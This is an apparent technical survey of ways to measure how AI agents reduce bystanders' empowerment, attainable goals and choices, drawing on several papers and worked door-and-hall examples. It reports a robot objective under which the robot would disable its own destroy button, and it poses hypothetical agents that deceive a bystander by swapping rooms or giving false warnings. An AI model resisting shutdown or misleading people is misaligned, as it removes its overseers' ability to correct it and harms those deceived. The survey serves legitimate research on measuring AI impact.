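D_B is a difference between averages, so gains can also cancel losses, and it can be zero or negative for an agent that seriously harms some people. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but 10% of all patients given the second treatment die when they would have survived without it. The paper's measure of harm therefore compares each outcome with what would have happened to the same person by default,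 and counts only cases where the person is worse off.

The same correction would help with disempowerment. Suppose doors 3 and 4 are normally locked, and an agent opens every door on half of the visits and scrambles them on the other half. A bystander loses 0.65 bits of empowerment on each visit when the doors are scrambled. But bystanders' average empowerment still rises from 1.37 to 1.52 bits, so D_B is −0.15 and the agent appears to be good for them.

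The experiments also don't calculate quite what the definition describes. The user and the bystander are path-planning programs that head for their goals. A planner that always takes the same shortest route has zero effective empowerment because its actions are certain in advance, so the definition applied literally would give a D_B of zero whatever the assistant did. The estimator avoids this by treating the bystander's moves as random. Yang and colleagues describe the result as a lower bound on effective empowerment, but it can't be one for a planner whose true value is zero. It is a lower bound on empowerment in the original sense, which is the most control the bystander could have.

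The estimator can give a very loose lower bound on a bystander's empowerment, because it tries each possible first action of the bystander and then moves everyone, including the bystander, at random for the remaining two steps. On a large open grid with five actions, a bystander who plans all three steps has log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits of empowerment. The first step alone, followed by two random ones, gives only 0.71 bits of information about where the bystander ends up.

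The assistant also moves at random in these simulated steps, even when the observer is evaluating an assistant that has learned to do something specific. Such an assistant might wait beside a door and shut it whenever the bystander comes near. The estimate of the bystander's freedom falls once the door is shut, but until then it is as high as it would be with a random assistant. The published rates therefore reflect only the situations an assistant has already brought about and leave out what it is about to do.

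Finally, because the simulated bystander never adapts, the calculation misses control that people give up voluntarily. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on assistants designed for one person, describes people who share an account and can see each other's conversations. Some used this to monitor whether others followed the rules, which encouraged self-censorship. People who censor themselves can still type whatever they like, so a calculation with fixed behaviour would find no loss of control. Effective empowerment could detect the loss, but only if the observer allowed the person's policy to differ between the two cases.

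### Compared with what?

The reference policy can change the result completely. The table gives the bystander's disempowerment, in bits, for one visit to the hall under three references. The random reference chooses among the agent's three options with equal probability, which leaves the bystander 1.47 bits on average.

| What the agent does | Reference leaves doors alone | Reference acts at random | Reference locks doors 3 and 4 |
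|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves doors alone | 0 | −0.85 | −0.95 |
| Locks doors 3 and 4 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Scrambles doors | 1.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

If the reference is an agent that acts at random, locking two of the four doors takes almost no control from the bystander by this measure, and leaving everything alone counts as a large gain. A random agent isn't a neutral reference because it gets in people's way some of the time. Its behaviour also depends on how the modeller lists the options. If the list included ten ways of scrambling the doors, a random choice would leave the bystander only 0.91 bits of control, and locking two doors would count as *empowering* the bystander by 0.46 bits.

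This affects the comparison between capability levels in Disempower-Grid. A random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do it, so the baseline falls as more harmful actions become available. The finding that more capable assistants don't always disempower more could be partly due to this falling baseline. Repeating the experiments with an assistant that does nothing as the baseline would settle the question.

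Inaction is a poor reference too when an agent continuously controls something, like the car on the winding road. For such cases, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests using a policy that experts know to be safe, but designing one takes a lot of work and isn't always possible.

Other agents complicate the choice further. Suppose a second assistant will lock doors 3 and 4 if the first one doesn't. Compared with inaction, the first assistant's D_B is zero because the doors end up locked either way, and the second's is also zero. Two agents can therefore disempower someone together while each scores zero. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have done so. They hold Eve's action fixed at what she actually did, which was not to steal, and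 ask what Bob would have had if Alice hadn't stolen either. In the hall, that means keeping the second assistant idle in the comparison, which makes the first responsible for the full 0.95 bits.

### Harm by omission

Whether an agent disempowers a bystander depends on what the agent is compared with. Suppose doors 3 and 4 are already locked and an agent with the only key leaves them locked. D_B is zero when this agent is compared with one that does nothing, but 0.95 bits when it is compared with one that unlocks the doors.

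Richens and colleagues argue that no single default suits every case. Someone who decides not to give Bob golf clubs has failed to benefit him, but a shop clerk who withholds clubs that Bob has already paid for has harmed him. A doctor who doesn't treat a patient harms them relative to standard care. A passer-by with no duty of care doesn't harm the patient by failing to help, although that failure may still be wrong. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) similarly argue that whether a customer harms a waiter by not tipping depends on whether tipping is the default, and they accept that reasonable people can disagree about defaults.

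Salge and Polani want a robot to prevent harm as well as avoid causing it, in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics. Their robot acts to raise a person's empowerment, whatever is limiting it. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way, and the robot does best by moving in front of the beam. By that standard, the robot fails if it leaves the beam unblocked, even though it didn't put the beam there.

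That standard is reasonable for the person a robot serves, but very demanding when applied to bystanders. An assistant that had to open every closed door for everybody nearby would have little time for its user. The case for using inaction as the reference is therefore stronger for bystanders, except where the agent has a duty to them. For example, it might hold the only key to a shared corridor, or have put an obstacle in someone's way earlier.

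Yang and colleagues call the trapped bystander in Disempower-Grid a case of omission, and a random assistant is a strange baseline for it. That assistant has no duty to free anyone, but it sometimes frees the bystander by accident when it bumps into boxes, so an assistant that never touches the box can score worse. An observer can measure omission separately by calculating D_B twice, first against an agent that does nothing and then against one that fulfils whatever duties people agree it has. The first figure measures what the agent took away, and the difference between the two figures measures what it owed the bystander but didn't provide.

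## How many goals other people can still reach

A person can have high empowerment, a measure of control in bits, and still be unable to reach any of their goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four goals and seven switches. If an assistant blocks the way to every goal but lets the person flip one switch or none at each of three steps, the person has 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. If the assistant disables the switches and opens the way to the goals, the person can reach whichever goal they like but has only about 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximized empowerment would therefore block the goals and leave the switches working.

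Another family of measures counts attainable goals instead, which requires a list of the goals a bystander might have.

### POWER with several players

POWER, the average attainable utility over many reward functions, originally described a single party. Stavrianos (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, extends it to games in which several players act at once. Each player has a randomly drawn reward function and a strategy that determines how they act for each one. A player's POWER is the most they could expect to earn if everyone else kept to their strategies:

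POWERᵢ = E[ max E[ Rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ] ]

The outer average is over player i's possible reward functions, the maximum is over the player's own actions aᵢ, and the inner average is over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ.

Turner first considered a different definition, which was what a player could achieve while everyone else tried to stop them. That would measure what a bystander can guarantee. The definition Stavrianos uses fits an agent that isn't trying to thwart anyone, but the observer has to find out what the other players actually do.

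Suppose a bystander and an AI agent each pick one of two doors at the same moment. If they pick the same door, the agent gets a prize worth 1. Otherwise the bystander gets it. The rewards always add up to 1, so this is a constant-sum game.

| Bystander's strategy | Agent's strategy | Bystander's POWER | Agent's POWER | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always door 1 | Always door 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always door 1 | Either door, equal chance | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
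| Either door, equal chance | Either door, equal chance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the agent gets the prize, but the bystander could have had it by switching doors, so both have a POWER of 1. When the agent becomes unpredictable, its own POWER stays the same and the bystander's falls by half. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWERs in any constant-sum game add up to at least the constant, and equal it only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone. Among skilled opponents in such a game, one player can therefore gain POWER only if another loses it. Outside an equilibrium, a mistake adds to the total twice, once as what the player could have earned and once as what the others can gain from it.

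In the comments on Stavrianos's post, a reader called adamShimi found this "pretty obvious", since better play in such a game leaves less for everyone else. Turner, who had expected the total to be the same whatever the players did, replied that it hadn't been obvious beforehand. Turner also valued being able to prove the intuitive conclusion with the same notion of power as the single-agent results. adamShimi then realized that POWER measures how well each player could do with everyone else held fixed, rather than who will win, and liked the idea somewhat more.

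Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, objected that total POWER is highest when everybody plays badly, although nobody is better off. Kokotajlo suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead, but Turner thought this would be misleading because it would hide a real change. The table supports Kokotajlo's objection, since the first row has a total of 2 even though there is only one prize and the two players can't both win it. An observer can avoid this problem by comparing the bystander's own POWER under different agent strategies.

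At the other extreme, all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos suspects that each player's POWER is then as high as it can be. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021), treats opposed and identical rewards as limiting cases of a more general relationship. But players with identical rewards also have to coordinate. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they meet behind door 2, 0.5 if they meet behind door 1, and nothing if they miss each other. If both habitually go to door 1, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of only 0.5.

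### Unrelated goals on a small grid

Most bystanders' goals are neither opposed nor identical to an agent's. Simulations of a human and an AI agent on a 3-by-3 grid show what can happen in such cases. Each party can be in any of nine cells, so there are 81 joint states. Each party's reward function assigns every joint state a random value between 0 and 1. To produce a correlation of 0.3 between their rewards, for example, the simulation gives both parties the same reward function 30% of the time and independent ones otherwise.

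The human learns first, finding the best policy for each reward function while the AI agent moves at random. The simulation then fixes the human's policies, and the agent learns the best response to them. This order reflects the assumption that AI systems will learn much faster than people can adapt. The human's POWER is based on the reward the fixed policies get alongside the trained agent, averaged over many pairs of reward functions.

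When the human and the agent have identical rewards, the human's POWER is highest with both in the centre, which has the most neighbouring cells. The agent's position matters more than the human's. The human's POWER is 0.9206 with the human in a corner and the agent in the centre, compared with 0.9139 when their positions are swapped.

When the rewards are independent, the human does best in the centre with the agent in a corner, and the human's POWER is lower when the agent has more options. The correlation between the two parties' POWER across the 81 states is about −0.5 in this case. It rises to zero when the correlation between their rewards is about 0.2, and to 1 when the rewards are identical. For reward correlations between 0 and 1, the human's POWER in a given state is a weighted average of its values for independent and identical rewards, because the simulation mixes those two cases.

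Unrelated goals were therefore enough to produce a conflict, even though the two parties could share a cell and couldn't block each other. This happened because the rewards were assigned to joint states, so each party's goal depended on where the other one was. If the human cared only about their own cell, an agent that couldn't block or push them would have no effect on their POWER.

The simulation may understate the human's POWER because the human keeps an outdated policy, and a human who could adapt to the agent would do at least as well. The correlation shows whether the human and the agent favour the same positions, but not how much the human has lost compared with a grid where the agent has no goal.

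### Power as a number of attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure in which a goal is simply a set of states that a person might want to bring about. A person either attains such a goal or doesn't, so there are no reward scales to compare. The first step is to calculate the person's capability C(s, g) for each goal g in state s:

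- If the goal already holds, C = 1.
- If the episode has ended without it, C = 0.
- Otherwise, C is γ times the expected capability in the next state, given how the person would act if they pursued g and how the AI agent actually acts.

Capability is therefore the discounted probability that the person would attain the goal if they tried. The person's individual power, in bits, combines all the goals:

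I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all goals g

In the hall, the bystander has five possible goals: being in the hall or in one of the four rooms. Suppose there is no discounting, the bystander gets one attempt, and the exponent ζ is 2. With the doors left alone, every capability is 1, so individual power is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. With doors 3 and 4 locked, two capabilities drop to 0, so individual power falls to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With the doors scrambled, the hall's capability is still 1, but each room's is 1/4, which adds (1/4)² = 1/16 to the sum. The total is 1.25, so individual power is log₂ 1.25 = 0.32 bits.

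| Measure | Doors left alone | Doors 3 and 4 locked | Doors scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (channel capacity) | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Individual power, exponent 1 | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| Individual power, exponent 2 | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Individual power, exponent 3 | 2.32 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.09 bits |

At exponent 1, each room in the scrambled hall adds 1/4, so the total is 2 and individual power is 1 bit, the same as empowerment. Heitzig and Potham prove that when a perfectly rational person makes a single choice and each outcome is a goal, individual power at exponent 1 equals or exceeds empowerment. For example, a person who can either stay in a room or try a door that sticks half the time has 0.32 bits of empowerment but log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits of individual power.

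Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the two measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five outcomes. The measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order, compared with 50% expected by chance. Every outcome was a possible goal, so the environments had no equivalent of the useless switches, which would reduce the agreement further.

Individual power also avoids two problems with measures based on observed behaviour. A bystander who always goes to room 1 has zero effective empowerment but full individual power, because individual power also counts what they could reach if they wanted another room. If an agent waits in the hall and locks whichever door the bystander approaches, the bystander's capability for every room is zero from the start, whereas the estimates in Disempower-Grid would not fall until a door had closed.

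### Where the formula comes from

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for individual power from a list of requirements, each of which narrows down the possibilities.

1. Relabelling the goals makes no difference, a higher capability for any goal means more power, and goals with equal capability in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher. The measure must then depend on a sum with one term per goal.
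2. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, so a capability of 0 adds 0 to the sum.
3. Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor, as a general delay would, doesn't change which of two situations ranks higher. Each term must then be a power of the capability, C^ζ.
4. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. This requires an exponent above 1.
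5. A person's power in two unrelated situations is the sum of their power in each, which requires a logarithm. For example, two separate halls offer 25 combinations of places, and log₂ 25 = 4.64 bits is twice 2.32.

The requirements for capability itself leave more freedom, and Heitzig and Potham openly choose the simplest function that satisfies them.

The fourth requirement is the most debatable. It ranks a choice between two certain outcomes above a choice between two coin tosses, which seems right, but it also lets an agent raise the score by making easy goals easier and hard goals harder. Suppose a person in the hall has two doors that each work half the time, and an agent changes them so that door 1 works 90% of the time and door 2 only 10%. At exponent 2, individual power rises from 0.58 to 0.86 bits. Yet a person who is equally likely to need either room still has an even chance of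 getting there, and one who needs room 2 has lost most of their access.

The case for an exponent of exactly 2 rests on symmetry. If a person can choose freely among five outcomes, their individual power is 2.32 bits. If one outcome is certain whatever they do, it is 0. If chance alone picks one of five outcomes, none of which holds at the start, an exponent of 2 gives −2.32 bits, the exact negative of the value for free choice. This symmetry is weak evidence of how much people care about reliability. An observer could calculate the result for several exponents and check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

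Heitzig and Potham also tested the measure as a training objective. In a small grid, a locked door stood between a person and most of the cells. A robot was trained to increase the person's power without knowing which cell they wanted to reach. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a simple case, but the experiment didn't test how well the measure describes real people's power, and it included no bystander.

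A high score can also depend on the agent's continued help. If only the agent can open the doors, and it opens whichever one the bystander asks for, the bystander's individual power is the full 2.32 bits. Heitzig and Potham find that a robot with this objective, given a pause button and a destroy button, would usually let a person pause it but would disable the destroy button, because its destruction would permanently remove the power that its help provides. They suggest including in the robot's calculations a chance that it breaks down or turns against people. An observer can similarly calculate people's power a second time, assuming that the agent has stopped working.

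### Adding up different people's power

Heitzig and Potham's group total P, which gives more weight to people with little power, is easiest to read when the inequality aversion ξ is 1. If each person has an effective number of goals X = 2^I, then

P = −log₂ Σ (1/X), summed over all people

If two people have the same large number of options, taking one option from one person is justified only if the other gains at least two. If the other person already has twice as many options as the person losing one, they must gain at least five.

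Shifting power from weaker people to stronger ones lowers the measure's score, even though shifting capability from a person's less attainable goals to their more attainable ones raises it.

P protects an individual less when more people stand to gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that if one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain for k others who started with 1 bit can offset the loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. At ξ = 1, this holds only for k = 1. If an agent reduces one person from two options to one and raises two others from two options to eight, P increases from −0.58 to −0.32. To rule out such a trade when a million people gain, ξ would have to be about 20, and P would then depend almost entirely on the people with the least power.

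P also falls when the group grows. P is 2.32 for one person with five options and 1.32 for two such people, although neither has lost any options. This makes P unsuitable for comparing groups of different sizes, but it can still be used to compare two agents' effects on the same people. Even then, the individual figures are worth reporting, because P doesn't show who lost options.

### One party's power over another

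None of these figures shows how much more damage an agent could do to a particular person. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure this for each pair of parties. The power of party j over party i is the amount by which j could reduce i's expected reward by changing a single action:

power(i, j) = (i's expected reward under everyone's current policies) − (i's expected reward if j takes the action that is worst for i, for one step)

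The calculation requires the affected party's reward function. Suppose the bystander in the hall earns a reward of 1 for reaching one particular room. The table gives the agent's power over the bystander for two such goals.

| Bystander's goal | Agent leaves doors alone | Agent locks doors 3 and 4 | Agent scrambles doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Room 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

An agent that leaves the doors alone has the most power, because it could still do the most harm. An agent that has already locked out a bystander who needs room 3 has no power over them, since nothing it could do would make them worse off. Li and Dennis likewise say a player has no power over another if all the player's actions cause the other the same loss. The measure therefore complements a measure of actual loss. It would also detect an agent that can cut off electricity to a million homes but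 hasn't, provided one action is enough.

If the observer knows only that the bystander is equally likely to need any of the four rooms, averaging the measure over these goals gives 0.875 for the agent that leaves the doors alone. This average assumes an agent that knows the bystander's goal and picks the worst action for it. An agent without that knowledge could do the most harm by scrambling, which would cause an average loss of 0.75.

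Li and Dennis use the measure to train agents that rely less on each other. In one of their games, an agent can choose a safe reward of 2 or a reward of 3 that its partner can reduce to 0. If the agent loses λ for each unit of power its partner has, it prefers the safe option once λ exceeds 1/3. For games with more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power of all the others and leave open whether a better method exists. Averaging can hide a single dangerous party. If one of ten others could reduce an agent's reward by 3 and the rest could not reduce it at all, the average is only 0.3, the same as if each could reduce it by 0.3.

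### How people pursue their goals

The figures for individual power in the hall assume a bystander who knows what each door does and always takes the best action. Real people make mistakes, and Heitzig and Potham consider it an advantage that their measure can include a model of these mistakes. But any error in that model changes the result.

Suppose the observer assumes that the bystander takes the intended action only 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. At exponent 2, the bystander's power is then 1.29 bits if the agent leaves the doors alone and 0.78 if it locks two of them. The measured loss is 0.50 bits instead of 0.74 for the same locked doors. If the bystander is actually reliable, this assumption makes the measured harm about a third too low.

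Underestimating how well people choose can make a restriction look like help. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person choosing from a menu on which each option attains a different goal. If the person is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the right option as any given wrong one, individual power at exponent 2 is highest with about six options, at 1.09 bits. With 20 options it is only 0.65 bits, because the person often picks a wrong one. An agent that removed 14 of the 20 would appear to empower the person. It may do so for someone who struggles with a long menu, but not for an expert who uses all 20.

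Overestimating people has the opposite effect. If an agent secretly swaps the rooms behind doors 1 and 2, and those behind doors 3 and 4, a bystander who knows about the swap still has 2.32 bits. One who trusts the old signs never gets to the room they want, so they can attain only the goal of being in the hall, and their power is 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that completely mixing up which goal leads to which outcome can reduce every capability to zero while leaving the information between goals and outcomes unchanged. The correct figure depends on how long the bystander takes to notice the swap, which cannot be determined from the doors alone.

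Heitzig and Potham's earlier work models people as acting from a mix of habit and imperfect planning, with beliefs about what other people will do. It also assumes that people expect the robot to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to encourage the robot to make commitments, not because it is realistic. An observer measuring an existing agent's effect should replace it with evidence of what people actually expect. Heitzig and Potham also warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, especially of human behaviour. This risk is greatest when the agent being assessed supplies the model.

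Records of real use offer a partial check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often people reach the goal they are pursuing with how often a goal chosen at random from the list is reached anyway. Both rates can be calculated from logs without a model of the person, though somebody has to record what each user was trying to do. The researchers combine the rates into a lower bound on how much a session reveals about the user's goal. That bound can be positive even when people reliably fail, so reporting the two rates separately is more informative. Neither rate covers goals that people have given up on. If everyone learns that doors 3 and 4 are locked and settles for rooms 1 and 2, the success rate in the logs will be 100%.

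## Influence on what others do, as opposed to what they can do

An AI agent can change what people do without changing what they can do. Suppose the agent leaves all four doors in the hall alone but tells the bystander that room 3 has a gas leak. The doors still work, so the bystander's empowerment is still 2.32 bits, but the bystander will probably stay out of room 3. Conversely, if the agent locks a door that the bystander never tries, the bystander loses an option but behaves exactly as before. An observer therefore needs a separate measure of how much an agent changes other parties' choices.

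### Comparing behaviour with and without an action

Much of the later work builds on a measure from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It compares how likely each of the bystander's actions is, given what the agent did, with the average over everything the agent might have done instead:

c(a_A) = Σ p(a_B | a_A, s) log₂ [ p(a_B | a_A, s) / p̄(a_B | s) ], summed over the bystander's actions a_B

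p̄(a_B | s) = Σ p(a_B | ã_A, s) p(ã_A | s), summed over the agent's possible actions ã_A

The first line is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero if the agent's action does not affect what the bystander does.

Suppose the bystander is choosing between doors 1 and 3, and the agent gives the gas warning half the time and otherwise says nothing.

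| | Bystander tries door 1 | Bystander tries door 3 | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent gives the warning | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.168 bits |
| Agent says nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.126 bits |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.147 bits |

For the warning, the sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3), or about 0.168. Silence also has a positive score, because a bystander who hears nothing is more likely than average to try door 3.

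The average, 0.147 bits, is the mutual information between the two parties' actions. Jaques and colleagues call their measure a social form of empowerment. Like effective empowerment, it is zero for an agent that always does the same thing, even if the bystander reacts strongly to it. An observer can avoid this by comparing the warning only with silence, which gives 0.53 bits no matter how often the agent speaks.

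### Common causes

*Analyzing Multiplayer Games using IMPACT*, a forum post by midco, describes a game in which a referee flips a coin, every player shouts the result, and everyone wins if it is heads. Any player's shout predicts all the others perfectly, so the mutual information between two players is 1 bit, although neither affects the other.

Jaques and colleagues rule out such cases by changing only the agent's action and keeping everything else the same, including what the other party sees and remembers. In the coin game, if one player shouted "tails", the others would still shout "heads", so the influence is zero. This is easy when both parties are programs whose inner workings are available. In another version, each agent learns a model that predicts the others from their past behaviour. A common cause can then look like influence if it is missing from the model's inputs.

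Outsiders who have only records face the same difficulty. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined language-model agents on a social network and reports that it was hard to tell whether neighbours resembled each other because of influence or because they were already similar.

An observer who has a simulator can rerun events with the agent switched off. *Influence Based Reward Shaping Without A Heuristic* (Gonzalez, Iyer and Tumer, 2025) does this with a rover that has to reach a target it can't detect and a drone that can detect the target. The drone guided the rover to the target in all 50 runs. With the drone frozen, the rover stayed near the start, moving back and forth between a few positions.

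### Agents that seek influence

Jaques and colleagues developed their measure as a training reward, to encourage cooperation. In one of their games, agents collect apples that grow only if an agent cleans a river. An agent with the influence reward learned to move only when going after an apple, so other agents could infer from its movements that an apple was outside their view.

In a version with explicit messages, agents that were more influenced by others' messages also earned more reward (the correlation was 0.67 in the river game and 0.34 in another game). Jaques and colleagues argue that a listener trained only on its own reward will ignore useless messages, so influential ones must be useful. They add that this may depend on repeated contact, because an agent that lies will lose its influence over time. That safeguard is missing when a person meets a persuasive agent only once.

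Another test shows that the measure doesn't separate influence on another agent's choices from influence on its options. One agent was trapped in a box, and a second could let it out or eat apples. The second agent opened the box in 88% of runs with the influence reward and in none without it. Opening the box gave the trapped agent new options, but it counted as influence because the freed agent then behaved differently.

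### Credit for making others more certain

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl et al., 2025) measures whether an agent makes other parties more certain about what to do. Its Intended Cooperation Values (ICVs) require only the parties' policies, not their rewards. They adapt the Shapley value, which divides the proceeds of a joint project by giving each participant the average of what they add across all the orders in which people could join. ICVs average over the orders in which the parties could act.

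1. Put the parties' actions for one time step in a random order, even if they really acted simultaneously.
2. Carry out the actions that come before the agent's, and look up the policies of everyone who comes after it.
3. Carry out the agent's action and look up those policies again.
4. Credit the agent with the total fall in the entropy of the later parties' next actions.
5. Average the credit over many orders and time steps.

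If the gas warning changes the bystander's probabilities from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the agent's credit is 0.53 bits. But if the warning lowers the bystander's probability of choosing door 3 from 0.9 to 0.1, the credit is zero, because the bystander is as certain as before. Selmonaj and colleagues therefore add a second score, which compares the parties' policies with each other and can reflect a change of preference.

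Franzmeyer and colleagues' "immediate choice" uses the same entropy with the opposite sign, since it treats a less predictable next action as a sign of more freedom. Selmonaj and colleagues explain their preference for certainty with a maze in which one player opens a lock for another. The second player gains a path but is also more certain what to do, because the new path leads to the goal, so low entropy can occur with more options.

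They tested whether this credit matches changes in value, meaning the reward each party's own trained network predicts for that party. How well the two matched depended on the game.

- **Foraging:** all the agents had to surround the same apple and pick it up together. When one moved into place below an apple, the others became more certain where to go and their expected reward rose. Over 500 episodes, certainty and value usually rose together.
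- **Tag:** predators chased prey. As they approached, the prey became more certain what to do, presumably because fleeing was the only sensible choice, but its expected reward fell.
- **Football:** just before one goal, teammates made the player with the ball more certain and opponents made the player less certain. Over 50 episodes, neither group had a noticeable average effect on that player's certainty or value.

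The tag result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use certainty as a sign of help, because help and threats can both leave someone with only one sensible choice. Selmonaj and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the setting to interpret the scores. They also state that the credit equals the mutual information between the agent's action and the others' decisions, but that can't be true in general, since mutual information is never negative and some of their reported credits are negative.

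### Influence on rewards and other outcomes

Two further measures cover the effect of an agent's behaviour on how well another party does. The Level of Influence, from Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization*, is the mutual information between one party's reward and the other's choice of policy, given the first party's own policy:

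LoI = I(R_B; π_A | π_B)

If an agent is equally likely to leave the hall as it is or to lock doors 3 and 4, its Level of Influence is 1 bit for a bystander who always tries to reach room 3 and zero for one who always goes to room 1. The first value is 1 bit whether room 3 contains a coat or a year's wages, because the measure doesn't depend on the size of the loss.

Chen and colleagues used the Level of Influence to predict when it is worth training an agent with a variety of partners. They tested four map layouts in each of four games. Within each game, the Level of Influence correlated with the benefit of more varied training, with coefficients from 0.86 to 0.99. With only four layouts per game, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to pass the usual two-sided significance test, and only one of the four correlations did. An observer would also need to know the bystander's reward to use this measure.

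In *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024) measure the size of one agent's effect on another as the difference between the highest and lowest expected reward that the first agent's choice of action could give the second. If a bystander who needs room 3 gets a reward of 1 when the agent leaves the doors alone and 0 when it locks them, the agent's influence is 1 whichever it does. They argue that no single quantity can express influence, because the right one depends on what it is used for.

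IMPACT, midco's proposal, works for any numerical outcome in any game. A variable's IMPACT is the expected outcome once its value is known, minus the expected outcome when only the things that determine it are known. In the coin game, the coin has all the IMPACT and the shouts have none, because the coin fully determines them.

Let the outcome be 1 if the bystander tries door 3 and 0 otherwise. If the agent gives the warning half the time, the expected outcome is 0.3 before the agent acts, 0.1 after the warning and 0.5 after silence. The IMPACT of the warning is −0.2 and that of silence is +0.2. Unlike a KL divergence, IMPACT shows the direction of the change. The post also proves that the variances of all the IMPACTs add up to no more than the variance of the outcome, so IMPACT is scarce. The outcome's variance is 0.21, of which the agent accounts for 0.04 and the bystander's own decision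 for 0.17.

However, IMPACT can miss effects that depend on a combination of actions. For example, several players might each flip a fair coin and win if the number of heads is odd. Any player could reverse the result by turning over their coin, but knowing how one coin landed leaves the chance of winning at one half, so every player's IMPACT is zero.

### Measurements among language models

Language models are convenient subjects because an experimenter can ask the same model the same question repeatedly, with and without another model's message. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven open-weight models and 238,682 texts. The models had to decide whether a text was sarcastic, whether its sentiment was positive, or whether the answer to a factual question was yes.

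Two models first labelled each text separately, ten times each, and explained their answers. When they disagreed, one model (the judge) saw its own answer and the other model's (the peer's), then labelled the text ten more times. The shift was the change in how often the judge chose the peer's label, so a rise from 20% to 90% was a shift of 0.7. The study counted shifts away from the peer's label separately, as backfiring. When the two models agreed, the judge's answers hardly changed, so being asked again is unlikely to explain the shifts.

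Most influence scores were above 0.5. Models that answered consistently could still be swayed. Gemma 27B gave the same answer in all ten runs for about 98% of the sarcasm texts, but its average shift towards its peers on that task was 0.89. Scores depended more on which model was the judge than on which was the peer, and smaller models were often as persuasive as larger ones from the same family.

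The result also depended on what the judge could see. The table shows the influence scores for one pair of models on the sarcasm task.

| Version of the test | Qwen 72B's influence on Llama 70B | Llama 70B's influence on Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 0.53 | 0.13 |
| Judge doesn't see its own first answer | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Neither answer comes with an explanation | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Qwen looks resistant in the main version, but it often moved further from Llama's answer, with a backfiring score of −0.58. An observer can't expect one influence score for an agent to hold for every listener, or even for the same listener with a different memory. The averages also give rare kinds of disagreement the same weight as common ones, so they don't show how often models change their answers in ordinary use. All seven models are small by the standards of late 2026.

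An agent can influence what others do without persuading them. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents, based on 13 models, recommend songs from a list of 48. Some could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. Every agent could choose any of the 48 songs, so the counts could affect only which ones they chose. When the songs were listed in random order, showing the counts shifted the distribution of recommendations about nine times as much, measured by KL divergence, as in an earlier experiment with people. When the songs were sorted by popularity, the shift was about four times as large as in that experiment. The comparison is rough because the people listened to the songs while the models read lyrics.

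For all 13 models, when the list was sorted by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did. The agents sent each other no messages, so an observer who read only messages would have missed this influence. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) similarly found that many changes of belief did not show in what the agents wrote.

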